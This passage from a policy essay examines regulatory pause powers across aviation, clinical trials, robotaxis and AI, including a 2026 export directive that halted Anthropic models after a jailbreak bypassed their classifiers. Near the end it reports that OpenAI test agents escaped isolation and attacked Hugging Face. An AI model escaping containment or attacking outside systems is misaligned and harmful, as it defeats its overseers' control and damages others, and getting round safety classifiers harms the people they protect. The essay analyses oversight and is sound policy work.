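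Dangers that depend on chance are even harder to judge, because a faulty valve may happen to hold. One remedy is for officials ordering a pause to record how likely they think the suspected fault is. If they say 30% in 100 cases, inspections should find the fault in about 30. If inspections find it in only five, the officials are too easily alarmed. If they find it in 80, the officials are underrating the danger and may be letting other faults go. This works only if someone examines the equipment before the operator repairs it, because repairs can destroy the evidence.

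When a pause depends on what someone knew or intended, no laboratory test can show whether it was right, and a full hearing may be the only way to find out. If the case is settled or withdrawn first, the answer remains unknown. In the penalty case against the TVA, the lawyers questioned nineteen people under oath, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board still found that the reason for Beth Wetzel's dismissal was in dispute. The NRC staff then dropped the case.

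An audit should also sample the warnings that did not lead to a pause, such as the broken bearing race and cracked lug that a repair company found on an MD-11 in 2007. Appeals cannot reveal cases where a regulator should have paused an activity but didn't, because operators appeal only the pauses imposed on them.

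## What wrong pauses and late pauses cost

Auditors can count an agency's mistaken pauses and the dangers it failed to stop, but someone still has to decide which mistake is worse. After a wrong pause, the operator loses money, and its customers or patients go without what it would have supplied. If a pause comes too late, people may already have died. How sure an official should be before ordering a pause depends on how these harms compare.

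### The threshold rule

Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real. Let *H* be the harm expected during the pause period if the danger is real and the activity continues, and let *D* be the cost of pausing for that period. Carrying on then has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, while pausing costs *D*. Pausing pays when

*p* × *H* > *D*, which means *p* > *D* / *H*

Suppose a 100-day pause would cost a factory $20 million. If a real fault would do $1 billion of expected harm in that time, the pause is worth its cost once the chance of a fault exceeds 20 / 1,000, or 2%. If the fault would do only $40 million of harm, that threshold is 20 / 40, or 50%. An official could reasonably act on a faint suspicion in the first case, but in the second would need about as much proof as a civil court requires.

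*H* accounts for the chance that a real fault does no harm before someone fixes it. A fault with a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in those 100 days has an *H* of $1 billion. If *D* is larger than *H*, the pause is not justified even if the regulator is certain the fault is real, and the regulator should look for a cheaper measure, such as a partial stop.

The earlier calculations for the chlorine plant left out the owner's losses when the valve really was bad. This rule includes them, which raises the plant's first threshold from 17% to 20%. The two methods give similar thresholds when *H* is much larger than *D*, but in the 50% example the earlier method would give 33%. Someone who thinks no owner is entitled to profits from a dangerous plant would prefer the earlier method.

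### Why the law might ask for more

At a threshold of 2%, 49 out of 50 pauses would stop something harmless. Fifty such pauses would cost $1 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so society would break even. But 49 owners would each have lost $20 million over a danger that did not exist. Compensation would cover their losses, but the pause laws described so far mostly leave the loss with the owner.

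A low threshold is also easy to abuse. Almost any official can claim that a danger has a 2% chance of being real, and the owner can hardly disprove it. In a March letter about clinical holds, Rep. Guthrie's office (2023) warned that the FDA's biologics center should not use them to gain more time to review a trial plan. One protection is to require specific facts but not a high probability. A gap in a maintenance log may indicate only a 5% chance that a valve is failing, but a judge can check that the gap exists.

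*H* is also hard to estimate. If an official's figure of $1 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right threshold for the factory could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The official who wants the pause often makes the estimate, which is a reason to demand more evidence. But officials can also underestimate *H*, and the most closely studied late pause of recent years probably began with an underestimate.

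### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had carried passengers for only 17 months. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which Boeing had not told pilots about, had responded by pushing the nose down.

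The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7, according to FlightGlobal. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a plane that pushes its own nose down, but it did not mention MCAS, as Aerospace America noted.

The FAA then estimated the remaining risk. Its analysis of December 3 appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that is highly critical of Boeing and the FAA. The analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS misfired. They predicted that, without a software fix, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while it waited.

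When Congress published the estimate a year later, Representative Peter DeFazio said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" with travellers' safety. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency replied that it had used the analysis to check its decision to issue the directive. Steve Dickson, who by then headed the FAA, told the hearing that "immediate aggressive action was being taken".

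Fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding the plane at once. But the figure covered 30 years and a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. If each flew for 30 years, it works out at

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 plane-years

The fleet had 387 planes by March 2019. On that estimate, flying all of them for the seven months until the expected fix carried about a 2.4% chance of a crash. If the harm of a crash is valued at $2 billion (roughly 190 deaths at $10 million each), the expected harm over those months was about $47 million, or $600 per plane per day. An idle airliner costs much more than that. So the threshold rule would not have supported a grounding on the FAA's own figures, even though the agency knew that the flaw was real.

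The figures were hard to believe, though. Boeing delivered nearly 150 planes between the two crashes, so about 240 were in service at the time of the first. Even if all 240 had flown for the full 17 months, they would have logged only 340 plane-years before one crashed. The FAA's estimate therefore implied that the directive had made the MAX at least 28 times safer. A reminder to pilots seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, although a single crash, which may have been bad luck, is weak evidence of a crash rate.

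Boeing had evidence that the assumption about pilots was too optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to recognise and react to that kind of fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA.

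A pause power that required a violation would not have helped that winter, because the FAA's own staff found in a draft review dated February 8, 2019, that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. The FAA's emergency power needs no violation, but its officials told two committee leaders on February 14 that they thought the first crash was a "one-off". They also did not take cheaper measures than a grounding, such as halting deliveries or requiring simulator training. On March 1 the FAA agreed to evaluate a Boeing proposal that would only require pilots to read about MCAS, though it doubted that this would be enough.

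### The second crash and the grounding

Nine days later, on March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

China grounded the MAX on March 11. By March 12, the European regulator and several others, including Britain's and Australia's, had done the same. That evening the FAA said its review of the data gave it "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

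Some FAA engineers in Seattle disagreed with the agency and recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX because the two accidents looked similar, the Transportation Department's inspector general later found, according to The Independent. On March 12 one of them drafted a new risk analysis. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reported that, according to an FAA official, the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The fleet's estimated risk was more than 13 times the level in the agency's guidelines.

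The officials had a reason to hesitate. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* says that the engineer never finished the analysis and that managers did not review it because they lacked detailed flight data. AVweb reported that the FAA was also receiving information about the plane's configuration that suggested MCAS might not have been involved.

On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also reported that investigators had found a part in the wreck showing that the wing flaps were retracted, the only position in which MCAS works. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he then walked to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA ordered the grounding that afternoon. Perez notes that it was the last of the world's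 main aviation regulators to do so.

If a crash is still assumed to cost $2 billion, a 25% chance of one in 60 days works out to an expected cost of about $21,500 per plane per day, up from $600 under the December estimate. An airline might still have argued that grounding cost more, but when an agency's estimate of a danger has risen 36-fold in 14 weeks, it should not put much trust in either number. The foreign regulators grounded the plane while they waited for better data. If the data had shown that MCAS was not at fault, they could have lifted the order within days.

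No MAX crashed during the three days the FAA hesitated; the harmful delay had begun in December. If the agency had grounded the plane on December 3 and the repair had still taken until November 2020, the grounding would have lasted 716 days instead of 616. Letting the MAX fly through the winter therefore saved the airlines at most 100 idle days per plane. The EPA's pause on the weedkiller DCPA also came after a long delay, but nobody can count that delay's victims as directly.

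### Twenty months on the ground

In November 2018, a Boeing official told pilots that the 737 MAX software fix might take six weeks. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) shows why it took two years. Investigations after the crashes identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the system to rely on two flight computers at once, and the FAA did not complete its final evaluation of how the new software handled failures until August 2020. Crews from four airlines tested the cockpit workload. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped assess the training, and FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the plane for two hours that September.

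The FAA rescinded the order on November 18, 2020, but before resuming flights, airlines had to make the changes in a new airworthiness directive and complete the required pilot training. The FAA also said it would individually inspect every MAX built during the grounding.

For the December estimate, the analysts had also assumed about seven months of flying with the flaw, but the fix took almost two years. If the FAA had let the planes keep flying until the fix was ready, the fleet would have faced the danger for roughly three times as long as assumed.

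The National Academy of Sciences later criticised the FAA's method for calculating these risks, citing insufficient training and expertise among other problems, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. Similar questions arose after two bird strikes in 2023 set off a device in the MAX's engines and caused smoke. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while it waited for a permanent software update. An audit released on April 21, 2026, found that the agency's review board had not fully resolved the accident investigators' concerns, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026). The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its policy but that more assessment was needed, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. Pilots' training simulators did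 not properly reproduce the problem.

### What a clinical hold costs

The harm from a wrong pause is harder to see than the harm from a late one, because there is no accident to investigate. The best data come from clinical holds, which researchers have studied mainly through their effects on company budgets and share prices.

*Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) uses the sales of 645 drugs and the budgets of 447 trials. It estimates that a day's delay costs about $800,000 in sales, far below the $4 million to $5 million the industry had quoted since the 1990s. The team has also published an estimate of $500,000. Running a trial cost an average of $7,829 a day in Phase 1 and $55,716 in Phase 3.

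Among the fiscal 2013 holds that the FDA lifted within a year, the median length was 111 days. For a Phase 1 trial, a hold of that length would cost about $870,000 in trial costs and $89 million in lost sales. The sales are lost only if the drug would have reached the market, so if one in ten drugs does, the expected loss in sales is $8.9 million.

Even these sums are only a rough guide to *D*. Smith and colleagues divided each trial's whole budget by its length, which gives the average cost of a day. An extra idle day may cost less, because a sponsor on hold still pays salaries but may save on doses and scans. Lost sales also exceed lost profits, and some of the money goes to a rival whose drug works about as well. The method also leaves out what patients lose when no rival drug exists.

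Share prices are useful because they reflect what investors expect a hold to cost over the drug's whole future. BioCentury's *Solid tumbles after clinical hold* (2018) reported that Solid Biosciences lost 65% of its value, about $600 million, in one day after the FDA stopped its trial of a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Arrowhead's shares fell 31% after a hold that followed the deaths of non-human primates in a separate study, according to Xconomy's *Arrowhead Stock Falls After FDA Places Hold on Clinical Trial*.

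These are extreme cases. Among 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, the median fall in share price after a hold over toxicity was 15% for small and medium-sized companies and zero for large ones. A small company may have only one promising drug. For a company worth $300 million, a 15% fall is a loss of $45 million, several times the expected loss calculated by the day-by-day method.

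Most of that $45 million may have little to do with the pause, however. Solid's investors learned on the same day that the FDA had stopped the trial and that the first patient to receive the drug had gone to hospital. The shares would presumably have fallen on the news about the patient alone. Halozyme's case comes closer to separating the effect of a hold from that of bad safety news. The company halted its own pancreatic cancer trial after monitors noticed a possible rise in blood clots, and its shares plunged. When the FDA added a formal hold days later, they slipped only 3%, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops a hold on Halozyme study*. Even that may understate the hold's cost, because investors had probably expected it.

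*The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) measured stock price reactions to the results of 13,807 trials using abnormal returns, the part of a price change that general market movements do not explain. Applying that method to holds would still mix the effect of the pause with the effect of the bad news that led to it. A better test would use holds over missing paperwork, from which investors learn little about whether the drug is dangerous. Only seven of the 39 cancer holds concerned manufacturing, and those took a median of 108 days to resolve, against 74 for the toxicity holds.

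CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes a student project that found 94 holds over four years, lasting 6.2 months on average. The project also found that an index of biotech shares fell in months with many holds. This is weak evidence of cost, since interest rates and many other factors move the index. The sample also includes only a small fraction of all holds, because most never become public.

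None of these methods counts the patients who get worse while they wait. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that this is the greatest harm of regulatory delay. It cites an analysis of how high a risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%, but the best limit for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9% and 27.8%, because patients with so little time lose more by missing a good drug than by trying a bad one. That calculation concerns approvals, but much the same reasoning applies to holds. A deadly disease raises *D*, so the FDA should need stronger evidence of danger to stop a trial for pancreatic cancer than one for motion sickness.

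### Making a wrong pause cheaper

Lawmakers can change *D* as well as the standard of evidence. In the factory example, a 100-day pause costs $200,000 a day and *H* is $40 million. One remedy is a review on day 10 that ends mistaken pauses. Another is a condition for restarting, such as replacing a suspect part, that the operator can meet by day 30. The table assumes that the repair removes the danger and that, without a pause, the factory would have run unrepaired for all 100 days.

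| Design | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Pausing pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day pause with no early exit | $20 million | $20 million | 50% |
| Review on day 10 that catches every mistake | $20 million | $2 million | 9% |
| Review on day 10 that catches half | $20 million | $11 million on average | 35% |
| Restart condition met on day 30 | $6 million | $6 million | 15% |
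| Perfect review and restart condition | $6 million | $2 million | 6% |

A quick review helps more than a restart condition if the reviewer is nearly always right, and less if the reviewer misses half the mistakes. A five-day review like the NTSB's, in which the judge must accept the agency's facts, will miss many of them. A quick review can also release a real danger. If *H* is $1 billion and the reviewer wrongly releases one in ten real dangers on day 10, expected harm rises by $90 million per real danger, more than four times the cost of the whole pause.

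A restart condition does not require anyone to settle whether the danger was real, which makes it more useful when the evidence is poor. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery by an approved method. Perez points out that neither that order nor the one for the 737 MAX set a date for the planes' return or made it depend on the end of the accident investigation. But operators with nothing wrong must also pay to meet the condition, as airlines did for MD-11s with sound bearings.

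The operator also has to know what condition would end the pause. In September 2020, 18 months into the grounding of the MAX, the FAA was still taking public comments on the plane's design changes. Until the agency settled those changes, airlines could do nothing to get their MAXs flying again. Offshore drillers had the same problem under the 2010 moratorium.

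## Pauses already imposed on AI systems

Authorities have stopped AI systems several times without relying on AI-specific laws. California used its permit rules for autonomous vehicles, Italy used European privacy law, and the US government used export controls. Each authority acted before any hearing, but they differed greatly in how much evidence they disclosed and how clearly they told the company what would end the pause.

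### Cruise's driverless permits

On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, test driverless cars and run them commercially. On the night of October 2, a car had hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she had fallen into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

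The rules let the DMV suspend a commercial permit if it determines from their performance that the vehicles are not safe for the public. The DMV wrote only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, a more tentative finding than the rule seems to require. Still, its evidence was better than a single crash usually provides, because the cars presumably ran the same software and another car in the same situation would probably have done the same thing. The FAA could reason similarly about the part that every MD-11 shared.

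The DMV's other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said that on October 3 Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024). The DMV depended on the operator to report what went wrong, as the FDA does in a running drug trial, so hiding a serious failure gave the agency good reason to doubt everything else the company had reported.

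Under the California Code of Regulations, the DMV normally gives 15 days' written notice before suspending a testing permit, but it must act immediately if public safety requires. Cruise got no advance notice, even though the DMV had held the full video for 11 days. The company had five days to request a hearing on its commercial permit, and the DMV had to hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit. A request did not lift the suspension. Still, even if Cruise had taken all five days to request the commercial permit hearing, it would have been heard within 26 days, much sooner than the 115 days Joseph Shea waited for a preliminary ruling from the NRC's commissioners.

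The suspension had no set length. Cruise had to show, to the DMV's satisfaction, that it had corrected the faults, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise had a fairly realistic chance of meeting this condition because it kept a third permit, for testing with a safety driver on board, which let it continue gathering evidence that its software had improved.

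Cruise never used it to bring back its robotaxis. Mathews (2024) recalled that Cruise also halted its driverless service in other cities, and that GM executives promised for more than a year that the cars would soon return. On December 10, 2024, 413 days after the suspension, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business because of the time and resources the business needed. The business was already losing money, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. But a company that spends heavily while its rivals keep operating may not survive a pause of uncertain length, which is the danger Justice Jackson described in *Ewing*.

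### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national privacy authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power to order OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for training its models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

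The Garante could establish much of this by reading OpenAI's privacy policy and trying to sign up, just as an FDA reviewer can see that a study is missing from a file. There had also been an incident ten days earlier, when a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

OpenAI had no chance to respond before the Garante's order took effect. It had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. It could have challenged the order in an Italian court, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and negotiated instead. Within two weeks the Garante had published a list of conditions, including a proper privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after it was blocked. The list probably shortened the pause considerably, because OpenAI could start on the changes without guessing what would satisfy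 the regulator.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years, so the ruling could not help the users who had lost a month of service.

On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it was stored, and gave the company 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply completely inadequate. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. As in the ChatGPT case, the Garante acted because it lacked information, but this time the company had also refused to supply it. DeepSeek, too, could go to court but had to comply in the meantime.

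A company that denies a regulator's authority has little reason to negotiate a return, and the order was also hard to enforce. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but DeepSeek had published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power could run a copy that sent no data to DeepSeek. Stopping those copies was beyond both the power and the purpose of a privacy order against one company.

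### The export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help an attacker. A method of getting around such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

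Most of what outsiders know about the next three days comes from Anthropic and unnamed officials. The times given for June 12 come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
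| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on Fable |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

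Amazon was an odd source for the warning, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not bar them from using the models, and those affected included security teams using Mythos to find flaws in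 their own systems.

### An export law applied to a chatbot

The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), no earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

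Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, fits poorly with a ban that covered a French hospital or a Canadian student. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

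It is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's legal theory was at least plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology, but that is a better reason to block those answers than to block every answer. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

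### A real bypass and a disputed danger

Both sides agreed that the bypass worked but disagreed about what it let people do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model.

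David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, considered the jailbreak far more serious, saying in a passage Rozenshtein quotes that it made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, so its own tests are weaker evidence than independent ones would be. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

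The government published no findings of its own. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military uses the models made possible. Officials gave reporters several further reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that one was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had already revoked, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials also complained that the company had not taken the danger seriously, and Politico reported that they saw export controls as a last resort after pleading for hours, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

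In terms of the threshold rule, the probability *p* that the safeguards had a flaw was close to 1, so the dispute was over *H*, the expected harm from leaving the model running. *H* should include only harm that attackers could not do just as easily with another model. If Haiku could write the same code, this bypass added almost nothing to *H*, and even certainty about the bypass would not justify a pause.

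The government could have argued more convincingly that Fable's safeguards might have worse flaws than the one already found. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable's users. Someone had bypassed them within three days of release, and Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour at once. Suspecting a flaw that nobody has seen is much like the FDA's concern about RGX-121 after a child given a similar therapy developed a tumour. That suspicion might justify a pause of a few days while testers searched for more bypasses, but it would not explain why foreign users were the problem, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

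Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. This answers the objection only if the danger came from Mythos's greater abilities, but the only jailbreak anyone had described apparently did not unlock them.

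The company also said it had tested the safeguards with the US government for weeks before the release and had received explicit approval to deploy Fable. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

### Few ways to challenge the letter

By its own account, Anthropic had a little over four hours between the 90-minute demand and the letter. After that it had few legal options. The U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from large parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rule that a licence holder normally gets a warning first and the sections under which courts review agency decisions. Vanda could at least make the FDA explain its hold to a judge, but a company that receives an "is informed" letter mostly has to rely on constitutional claims or argue that the agency exceeded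 its powers. Judges tend to be cautious about both when national security is involved.

Anthropic obeyed the order and sent technical staff to Washington. The only lawsuit reported at the time came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge therefore decided whether the directive was lawful, and like many short pauses, it would not appear in any count of reversals.

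Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked some of the questions a court might have asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidentiary threshold the department had applied and whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the order, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26.

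### The return of the models

Lutnick partly lifted the order that day. Mythos returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Mythos was less protected than Fable, but the government knew who these users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

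For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers rated highly the same safeguards that the government had found inadequate on June 12. But this account of the center's view comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and researchers can think highly of safeguards that still have a gap.

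The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so some users still get a slightly less useful product than the one Anthropic withdrew.

Other terms had little to do with the bypass. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to share information about jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. These commitments may well be sensible, but the letter of June 12 had not listed them as conditions, and a company that wants its main product back is in a weak position to refuse. In Italy the Garante published its list of demands less than two weeks into the pause, so outsiders could at least compare them with its original complaints.

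The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, compared with a median of 111 days for clinical holds that the FDA lifted within a year. Both sides had strong reasons to settle. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. A smaller developer might not have had daily meetings with the government or the staff to build a new classifier in two weeks.

The directive probably affected other companies too. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest and without any formal order. It first offered the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A developer that had just seen Fable become unavailable would find such a request hard to refuse. Delays like this are effectively pauses, but they have no stated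 trigger, no deadline and no order for anyone to appeal.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often harmful AI systems are stopped. To investigate this, Perez examined some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance, and 1,213 remained in the final analysis. The analysis found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of them, about 970. Fixing the protocol first matters because adjusting the definitions after seeing the results can considerably raise or lower a rate like this.

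Perez looked at cases where someone could have stopped an AI system but nobody did, and asked what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as false information or unfair decisions, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, because nobody had clear authority to order a stop. Cases involving physical harms, or AI agents that act on their own, mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. The first finding fits Perez's survey of forty AI laws and other governance documents, only seven of which contained binding requirements about stopping.

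An incident in July 2026 shows why agents are harder to stop. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Even a regulator with full legal authority could not have issued a useful order in those four days, because it would not have known whom to send it to. Under the Fable directive, by contrast, Anthropic could switch the model off within hours, but the government's authority to demand it was uncertain.

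The 80% figure is uncertain. Collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, and a journalist who describes a harmful chatbot may not mention that the company later switched it off. The coders would then record no stop even though there was one. The two models may also make the same mistakes, since they were probably trained on much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system, and what prevented them, involves even more guesswork because the stop never happened.

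Incident data also leave out systems that were stopped before they caused harm. Suppose 100 AI systems are about to cause harm, and their operators stop 60 of them in time. The other 40 cause harm and make the news, and someone then stops eight of those. A researcher who studied the 40 reported incidents would find no stop in 32 of them, or 80%, although people had stopped 68 of the 100 dangerous systems. The real proportion of early stops could be much lower than in this example, but nobody counts them. The figure also does not show how many of the 970 incidents called for a pause, since some harms, such as a single faked video, are over before anyone could order one.

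## Rival designs for an AI pause power

Two events in the summer of 2026 gave American lawmakers reasons to write an AI pause power into law, but they pointed to different designs. In June the government stopped two Anthropic models under an export law that may not have covered them, which suggested a need for firmer limits on officials. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, which suggested that officials needed a power they could use quickly.

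Two bills reached the House of Representatives on July 23. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous frontier model. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more members from each party. H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after something has gone wrong.

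In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would require the Commerce Department to go to court to stop a model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). On November 18 California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Neither proposal is law, whereas the European Union's AI Act already lets regulators restrict AI systems and models.

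| Design | Trigger | Who decides | In force before review? | Standard of review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
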